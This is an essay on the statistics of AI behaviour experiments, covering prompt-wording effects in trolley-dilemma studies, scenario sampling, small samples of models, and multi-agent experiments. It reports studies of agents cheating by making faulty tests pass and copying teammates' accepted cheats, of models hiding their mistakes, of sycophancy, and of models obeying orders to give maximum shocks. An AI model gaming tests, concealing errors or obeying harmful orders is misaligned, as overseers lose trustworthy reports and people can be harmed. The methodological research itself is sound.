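Even with accurate scores and the right test, a finding can depend on the wording of one prompt. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, gave two OpenAI models two moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, favours saving the five in both cases.

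GPT-4o answers directly, while o1-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Each received 1,000 separate requests per dilemma. The trolley prompt stated that the model knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no with the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. For pushing the man, the rates were 0% for GPT-4o and 40.1% for o1-mini, although o1-mini also refused to answer a third of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's answers had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew.

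The differences are 28 and 22 standard errors from zero, so random variation in the sampled answers can't explain them. But the experiment had only two scenarios, each with one wording. A t-test that treats the two dilemmas as a sample of moral dilemmas has one degree of freedom, and with differences of 57.7 and 40.1 points, its p-value is 0.11. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other dilemmas or other prompts.

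### Four models and four wordings

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then. With the original trolley prompt, the reasoning models again answered yes far more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes 99% of the time.

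Himmelreich then tried four wordings of each dilemma, with 100 requests per model and wording. The first was the original. The second reversed the order of the options to "No or Yes", the third described the situation in full instead of naming the dilemma, and the fourth replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table shows how often each model answered yes to pulling the lever.

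| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Options reversed | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4o's low rate under the original wording came mostly from not answering. It refused 21% of the time, gave no clear answer 48% of the time, and otherwise split almost evenly between yes and no. Himmelreich attributes this to safety measures that react to a request for advice. That explanation is probably incomplete, because GPT-4o answered yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma in full and still included the question "Should I pull the lever?" Changing either the opening or the question was enough to stop the evasions, so they seem to have required both the dilemma's name and the request for advice.

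GPT-4o-mini's 99% is weaker evidence against the original finding than it appears, because the model also answered yes to a version of the trolley prompt that swapped the meanings of yes and no. It may have favoured that word. The results for GPT-4o itself are better evidence, because it gave the utilitarian answer about as often as the reasoning models when the prompt described the dilemma in full or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible.

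The footbridge results are more mixed. GPT-4o never answered yes under any wording. The rate for o3-mini was 2% with the original wording and with the options reversed, 71% with the full description and 53% with "morally permissible". The full description also raised o3's rate, from 5% to 43%. The reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to endorse pushing the man, which supports part of the original claim. But GPT-4o-mini went from 7% with the original wording to 92% with "morally permissible". The rate for o3-mini minus the rate for GPT-4o-mini was −5 points with the original wording, +2 with the options reversed, +71 with the full description and −39 with "morally permissible". A researcher who used only one wording could have found that o3-mini was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o-mini, much less so, or about the same.

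Some of this variation is reasonable, since an act can be permissible without being advisable. A model's answers are therefore consistent if they call pushing permissible but advise against it.

The original comparison also used only one reasoning model, and that model may have been unusual. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, the full o1 model made moral choices in a pattern similar to GPT-4o's, while o1-mini had a much stronger preference for saving larger groups.

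The yes rate also varied with the date of the requests. For the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o's yes rate was 41.5% in the first study, 30.3% on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, all with the same version of the model. The drop over those nine days is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A thousand requests in one session measure that session's rate precisely, but not how much the rate varies between days. OpenAI's responses include a field that identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich did not record it but recommends that others do.

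*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to this kind of question just two weeks after its release in 2022. When asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five, it argued for the sacrifice under some wordings and against it under others. Two of the three researchers who wrote the original trolley study wrote this paper with a colleague.

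### New labels for the same choices

Adding scenarios doesn't solve this problem if they all share one template. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that put the Moral Machine experiment to language models. The brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the model chooses which of two groups should survive. A program generated 50,000 such dilemmas by varying details such as the number, age and sex of the people. Oh and Demberg tried 16 wordings in all, with small changes such as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", using different separators and reordering the options.

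| Model | Choices that changed with the new labels | Same choice under all 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 36% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 20% | 12.6% |

A model that chose at random would make the same choice under all 16 wordings in only 0.003% of dilemmas. The largest model therefore had some stable preferences, mainly for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets.

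The new labels also produced spurious moral preferences. With them, LLaMa2-7B-chat almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. This should have shown no moral preference, but the program hadn't balanced the order of the options. In dilemmas about numbers, for example, the first option spared the larger group about three quarters of the time, so a model that always picked the second would seem to prefer saving fewer people. The resulting preferences were highly significant, and nearly all were the reverse of those found with the original labels. Balancing the order of the options removes this artefact, while adding more dilemmas only gives a more precise estimate of it.

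The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would presumably have changed even if Oh and Demberg had repeated the same wording. A five-day project in 2026 compared rewording with repetition. It tested 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, repeating each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 rewordings four times. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score more than repetition did. The evidence was weaker in the honesty and persuasion tests.

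Few rewordings had a consistent effect. Framing the request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, but this was one pattern picked from many combinations of test and wording. The answers, about 12,000 in total, also came from only seven original prompts, and seven is too few to show how sensitive models are to wording in general.

### Fixed and random scenarios

Statisticians call a factor fixed if a conclusion covers only the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels stand for a larger set. Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) describes the mistake of analysing words as fixed but generalising as if they were random. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Psychologists may study attitudes to race by showing people photographs of particular Black and White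 faces, but they seldom allow for the other faces they could have used.

Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that results from such an analysis apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which both people and words varied. They found that tests allowing for only one of the two can, in extreme cases, give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

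An experiment on one model has no sample of participants, so only the scenarios can represent a wider set. In the running example, the average rise is 15 points whether we treat the eight scenarios as fixed or random, but the uncertainty differs.

| | Scenarios fixed | Scenarios random |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Average effect in these eight | Average effect in the pool they came from |
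| Sources of uncertainty | Trial noise | Trial noise and differences in the effect between scenarios |
| Standard error (points) | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 95% interval (points) | 6.5 to 23.5 | −0.5 to 30.5 |
| Test result | z = 3.4, p = 0.0006 | t(7) = 2.29, p = 0.056 |
| Likely average in a repeat (points) | 3 to 27, with the same eight | −7 to 37, with eight new ones |

The last row gives the range that should contain the result of a second experiment of the same size 95% of the time. Someone who reran the same eight scenarios could expect another rise, but with eight new scenarios they might see no rise, or even a small fall.

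The p-value of 0.0006 supports the claim that the added sentence raised the average rate at which this model hid its mistakes in these eight scenarios. It doesn't show that the sentence had an effect in every scenario. Without scenarios 3 and 7, the average rise is 5.8 points, with a standard error of 4.9. The p-value of 0.056 applies to the broader claim that the sentence makes the model hide its mistakes in scenarios of this kind, so quoting 0.0006 for that claim overstates the evidence.

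### When nobody drew the scenarios at random

The obvious objection to the random analysis is that the experimenter wrote the eight scenarios by hand rather than sampling them from a pool. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection by stating that their p-values concern their particular set of scenarios and that claims about a wider population are out of scope. Their benchmark uses 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm to test whether AI agents act only on requests that someone has the authority to make. The two scenarios in a pair differ in one piece of information, such as whether the system has verified the author of a memo, and the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. Ten models got both scenarios right in 49% of pairs when they received source labels and a list of permissions, and in 5.8% when they did not.

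This avoids an assumption that the researchers couldn't defend, but it gives a reader from another company little evidence about their own setting. Siu and colleagues offer the general advice that software around the model should enforce permissions, because models are unreliable at it. The p-values can't support advice that broad. A second set of 45 pairs, set in a hospital, supports it better. Giving models the relevant information helped there too. The success rates for the three kinds of test were 39%, 57% and 64%, compared with 52%, 50% and 50% in the consulting firm. The direction of the effect carried over to the hospital better than its exact size did.

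The analysis also departs from the stated scope by bootstrapping its confidence intervals over the 45 pairs in each test, which treats the pairs as a sample. These intervals are wider than necessary for claims about a fixed set.

Miller takes the opposite approach and assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. Researchers can then draw conclusions about the underlying skill, which is usually what readers want to know about, and not just about the questions asked. But the assumption is false for most handwritten tests.

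A reasonable reading is that the pool consists of other scenarios the same author might have written with the same method and slant. The random analysis is still useful as a minimum standard. If a result is too uncertain to predict what would happen in the author's next eight scenarios, it is a poor basis for claims about situations the author would never have thought of. The test can be too strict, however, if the author deliberately made the scenarios more varied than a random draw would be.

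Researchers can define the pool of scenarios explicitly by listing the settings, stakes and kinds of mistake that interest them, then drawing combinations at random. The Moral Machine program did something similar, but all its dilemmas shared the same template and labels. Random sampling supports conclusions only about the pool they defined.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that earlier advice focused on the number of stimuli and implicitly treated any set of them as representative. It recommends choosing stimuli to check that an effect occurs for the reason the researcher has in mind. Wells and Windschitl similarly warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few stimuli can undermine what an experiment measures as well as how far its results generalise. In the trolley study, the original prompt partly measured GPT-4o's tendency to avoid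 answering. Three new wordings of one dilemma exposed this flaw, which a hundred more dilemmas with the same opening and the same request for advice might have shared.

### Why paraphrases are not new scenarios

Rewording scenarios is an easy way to get more prompts, so an experimenter may be tempted to count each version as another scenario. Suppose the experimenter in the running example writes five versions of each scenario and runs 20 trials of each version under both conditions. This gives 40 differences between control and treatment, one for each version. A t-test that treats them as independent would have a standard error of about 3 points, and a 15-point rise would give a p-value below 0.0001.

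But the 40 prompts describe only eight situations. If the added sentence has a large effect in scenario 3 because of what happens in the story, it will probably have a large effect in all five versions. With W wordings per scenario, the variance of the average effect is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{SW} + \frac{\nu}{SWK}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect between scenarios, $\omega^2$ is its variance between wordings of the same scenario, and $\nu/K$ is the trial noise as before. More wordings reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. If wording made no difference in the running example, five versions would lower the standard error from 6.5 points to 5.2, the same as running 100 trials of each original prompt. No number of paraphrases could bring it below about 4.9 points.

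The remedy is to average over the wordings of each scenario and run the t-test on the eight averages. Miller's clustered standard errors serve the same purpose when there are many scenarios. Miller's example has 2,500 translated maths questions, which form only 250 groups.

However, averaging can hide a result that readers need to see. GPT-4o's yes rates for the trolley problem average 57% over the four wordings, but the separate rates show that the model nearly always answered yes under two wordings and seldom did under the other two.

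## Eleven models and teams of agents, and what counts as one observation

More scenarios and wordings can broaden a finding about one model, but a claim about language models in general needs a sample of models. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 models in a single situation adapted from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1963 study. In that study, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum level.

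In the new version, the model plays an assistant teacher with 12 shock buttons, and fixed rules determine what the experimenter and the learner say. Whenever the learner gets a word pair wrong, the experimenter tells the model to press the next button. If the model refuses, the experimenter insists, up to five times over the whole run. The run ends if the model still refuses after that.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied whether the model could see the comments it had added to its earlier decisions, whether the experimenter's fifth and last demand threatened to shut the model down, and whether the software inserted a button press in the model's name on every second turn. Each of the eleven models ran 30 times under each of the eight combinations, for 2,640 runs. The 30 runs differed only in the words and the learner's answers, which followed ten random sequences used three times each. All 2,640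 runs therefore belong to one scenario.

### Averages and maximums over 30 runs

The paper gives an average, minimum or maximum over the 30 runs for each model and condition, and its charts show these figures averaged across models. Pihlakas and Dagohoy state that they ran no significance tests. Their main conclusion is that most models reached or approached the final button before refusing.

That conclusion depends on which summary a reader uses. Every model except Kimi K2.5 pressed the final button at least once, which makes ten of the 11. But a maximum can come from one unusual run. In one condition, MiniMax-M2.5 had an average of 0.8 and a maximum of 12, and the run that produced that maximum was the only one of its 240 that reached the final button. Maximums also rise with the number of runs. A model that presses the last button 2% of the time has a 45% chance of doing so at least once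 in 30 runs and a 99% chance in 240.

In the published counts, 800 of 2,640 runs (30%) reached the final button. Three models (LFM2 24B, Gemma 3n and gpt-oss-20b) account for 615 of those 800, and the rates for single models range from 0% to 96%. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate would be 29% to 32%. Treating the 11 models as the sample gives an interval of about 5% to 55%. The experiment shows that some open models will obey to the end in this situation, but it gives little evidence of how often a typical one would.

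### A paired test across the 11 models

Software that runs AI agents often trims their message history to save money or space. Pihlakas and Dagohoy advise keeping a model's comments in that history, because the models seemed to go further without them. Their tables contain enough detail to test this. The test below is a new calculation from their published figures.

Each model had 120 runs with its comments kept and 120 with them removed.

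| Model | Final button pressed, comments kept | Final button pressed, comments removed | Change in average highest button |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 66 | +3.03 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 5 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 | +2.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 18 | +0.96 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 83 | 119 | +0.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 | 99 | +0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 33 | +0.28 |
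| LFM2 24B | 113 | 117 | +0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 2 | −1.02 |
| All | 330 of 1,320 | 470 of 1,320 | +0.89 |

Removing the comments raised the share of runs that reached the final button from 25.0% to 35.6%. A pooled test on the runs gives z = 5.9 and p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹. A paired t-test on the 11 models gives a standard error of 4.6 points for the same 10.6-point difference, so t(10) = 2.31 and p = 0.044.

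The average highest button uses more of the data because it also reflects changes in models that rarely or never reach the end. It rose by 0.89 buttons (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.66, p = 0.028). A sign-flip test gives p = 0.031. Excluding DeepSeek-V3 would raise the p-value to 0.052. This is moderate evidence that removing comments makes open models more obedient in this script. The experiment tested only one situation, so the evidence doesn't extend to others.

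The same calculation supports Pihlakas and Dagohoy's impression that the shutdown threat mattered least. With the threat, the average highest button changed by 0.02 (interval −0.18 to 0.23). However, the threat came only with the fifth demand, so a model that seldom refused never received it.

Inserted presses raised the average in all 11 models, by 0.87 buttons (p = 0.0004). This could be because models tend to continue a pattern of pressing, or because a model in this condition made only half the decisions and so had fewer chances to refuse. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

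### When models are related

This experiment has at most eleven independent units for a claim about language models in general. The number is probably smaller, because developers train models on overlapping data, sometimes use one model's output to train another, and release several versions of the same design.

Models from the same developer can behave alike, as OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did. The experiment required each reply to begin with PRESSED or REFUSE, and the software discarded any reply that didn't and asked again. Depending on the condition, gpt-oss-120b broke this rule in 33% to 62% of its replies and gpt-oss-20b in 32% to 48%. None of the other nine models exceeded 20%. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe that most of the discarded replies were refusals, some of which turned into compliance on the second attempt, although they haven't checked this. If so, the two models' scores share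 a distortion that the other nine mostly lack. Averaging the two models' scores and counting them as one observation raises the p-value for removing comments from 0.028 to 0.037.

Similarity across all the models would matter more. If shared training data gave any two models' effects a correlation of 0.1, 11 models would carry as much information as 5.5 independent ones, by the formula for the variance of correlated answers. The t-test doesn't account for this, because it estimates uncertainty from the differences between models, and shared influences make those differences smaller. The true standard error would be about 1.5 times the calculated one, and the p-value would be about 0.12 instead of 0.028. Nobody knows the real correlation, and whether a shared influence matters depends on the claim. An influence common to all current models doesn't weaken a conclusion about current models,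 but it does weaken one about future models built differently.

### Why tests with few groups give false alarms

Some common methods produce too many false positives when there are few models, even if the models are unrelated. Didenko and colleagues treat each model as a cluster in their benchmark of cultural values, which covers 20 models, 11 of them in two languages. They estimate that tests on 11 to 20 models have a false positive rate of 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this the "few clusters" problem and warn that it can also occur with many clusters.

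With one difference per model, the clustered standard error is slightly too small, and the 1.96 multiplier is also too small, as it was for eight scenarios. Both errors raise the false positive rate. If the models are independent and their effects follow a bell curve, the rate is about 7% with 20 models, 9% with 11 and 15% with five. It can be higher in regressions with groups of very different sizes.

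The paired t-test avoids both errors. *Cluster-Robust Inference: A Guide to Empirical Practice* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a general version that Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed in 2010. The researcher estimates the effect separately in each group, then runs a t-test on those estimates with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. According to *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (2021), the test remains valid even if the estimates have different variances, provided they are independent and normally distributed.

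With very few models, a valid test has little power. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 with five models, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two, so only very consistent effects can reach significance. Lin therefore advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat comparisons between models as descriptive and not to generalise beyond the models tested. Lin suggests using at least 20 AI models when fitting a multilevel model that estimates how much they vary.

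### Cheating in teams of agents

Separate runs of a single model can also stop being independent if the agents read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

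In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds and could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, even though the record was still empty.

Either belonging to a team or the wording of the instructions could have encouraged cheating, because only the instructions for teams included a sentence saying that the system would label a submission "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests. The third experiment gave this sentence to agents working alone and withheld it from agents in teams.

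| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% (first experiment) | 44%, or 30 of 68 (third experiment) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6%, or 4 of 68 (third experiment) | 33%, or 133 of 408 (second experiment) |

The sentence accounts for the gap, and being in a team seems to add nothing before there is any work to read. The four figures come from three experiments with partly different problems, so small differences between the figures mean little. The difference within the third experiment is 38 percentage points, which is about five standard errors if each agent counts as independent.

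### Why the team becomes the unit

In the first round of the second experiment, each agent worked in a private copy of the task and had nothing from other agents to read. Agents given the same problem were therefore independent, much like repeated trials of one scenario. From the second round on, a single accepted cheat could reach the whole team. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves.

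A simplified example shows how much information this removes. Suppose agents cheat 7% of the time on their own, but 94% of the time in the second round if anyone in their team cheated in the first. A team of four has a 25% chance of at least one cheat in the first round. In the second round, nearly all the agents in about a quarter of teams will then cheat, while agents in the other teams will rarely cheat. The ICC within teams is 0.69, so after adjusting for the design effect, the four agents count as 1.3 independent ones. In a team of 16, the chance of a first-round cheat rises to 69% and the ICC to 0.73, so the 16 agents also count as only 1.3. Running more teams would therefore make the estimated cheating rate more precise, while making each team larger would add almost no precision.

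Vaid lists the second experiment as n = 1,224, which counts each of 408 agents three times, once per round, according to the methods section. If all 17 problems had the same mix of teams, each had two teams of 4 and one of 16, for a total of 51 teams. The sample is therefore closer to 51 than to 1,224 for a question about what happens after agents start reading the record, and it is 17 for a claim about programming problems in general. The total of 20,111 agents across all the experiments also counts some agents more than once. Counting each agent once in the two experiments with several rounds lowers it to about 12,400.

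The statistical tests do not account for teams. Within each experiment, Vaid compared conditions separately for each problem and combined the results, which accounts for cheating being more common on some problems than others. The pooled analysis of all the experiments has random intercepts for the problem and for each combination of experiment and model, but no term for the team. After adjusting for the problem, both methods treat agents who shared a record as independent.

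In many of the experiments this omission does little harm, because the teammates were not real. Vaid took code from an agent that had cheated in the second experiment, planted it in a record, and showed the record to new agents who never saw one another's work. Those agents could not influence each other, so it is reasonable to count each one as a separate observation for a given problem and record. Another experiment used 180 separate small networks and measured one worker in each, so counting by agent or by network gives the same number of observations.

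The omission matters more in the largest experiment, which has 12 networks of 256 positions each. In it, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. The 9,167 observations come from 2,292 agents over four rounds, and cheating could pass from neighbour to neighbour throughout. Twelve networks can still be good evidence of such a large gap. If the gap had the same direction in all 12, a sign-flip test with the network as the unit would give a p-value of 0.0005. The networks are much weaker evidence on whether their layout or warnings from honest agents slow the spread, because those features vary between networks. If the networks were divided evenly among the four combinations of layout and warnings, each combination would have only three.

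For claims about AI agents in general, the relevant sample size is six models, five of them from OpenAI and three of those from the GPT-5.6 family. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied 16,129 of the 20,111 observations. The effect of an accepted cheat is large enough to be convincing for that model, but the evidence that it holds across developers comes mainly from one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

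### What preregistration adds

Preregistering an experiment means recording its design and analysis before collecting the data. Vaid's protocols fixed the sample size, the primary outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result, and included dated notes on later changes. Preregistration prevents a researcher from trying several outcomes or units of analysis and reporting the one with the lowest p-value. The temptation to do so is strong in AI experiments because, as Lin points out, new data cost so little.

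The Milgram-type experiment, with three factors and at least nine outcome measures, shows how much freedom a researcher has without such a plan. For the effect of removing comments, the p-value was 0.028 with one outcome and 0.044 with another. Correcting for the three factors as a family raises the 0.028 to 0.056 under Holm's method but only to 0.042 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Each choice is defensible, and a reader can't tell which one a researcher would have made before seeing the data.

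Lin suggests registering a study in two stages, because writing good prompts takes trial and error. Researchers first register how they will develop and check their prompts and measures, then add the final protocol before running the main experiment. If they later depart from the plan, they should explain why and still report the original analysis.

Vaid stored the registered protocols in the project's own repository and plans to release them with the published article. An independent registry would give stronger proof of the dates, because the owner of a repository can alter its history. The protocols apply Holm's method within each experiment, not across all 17. If none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 58%. This is a reason for caution about the weaker results, but not about differences of 40 points.

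A registered plan can still specify the wrong analysis. If it treats teammates as independent, the p-values will be too small even if the researcher follows the plan exactly. Registration also doesn't make one script representative of other situations, or five related models representative of other models. Vaid registered the second experiment before running it, but its design still combined team membership with the sentence about accepted work, so separating them took another experiment.
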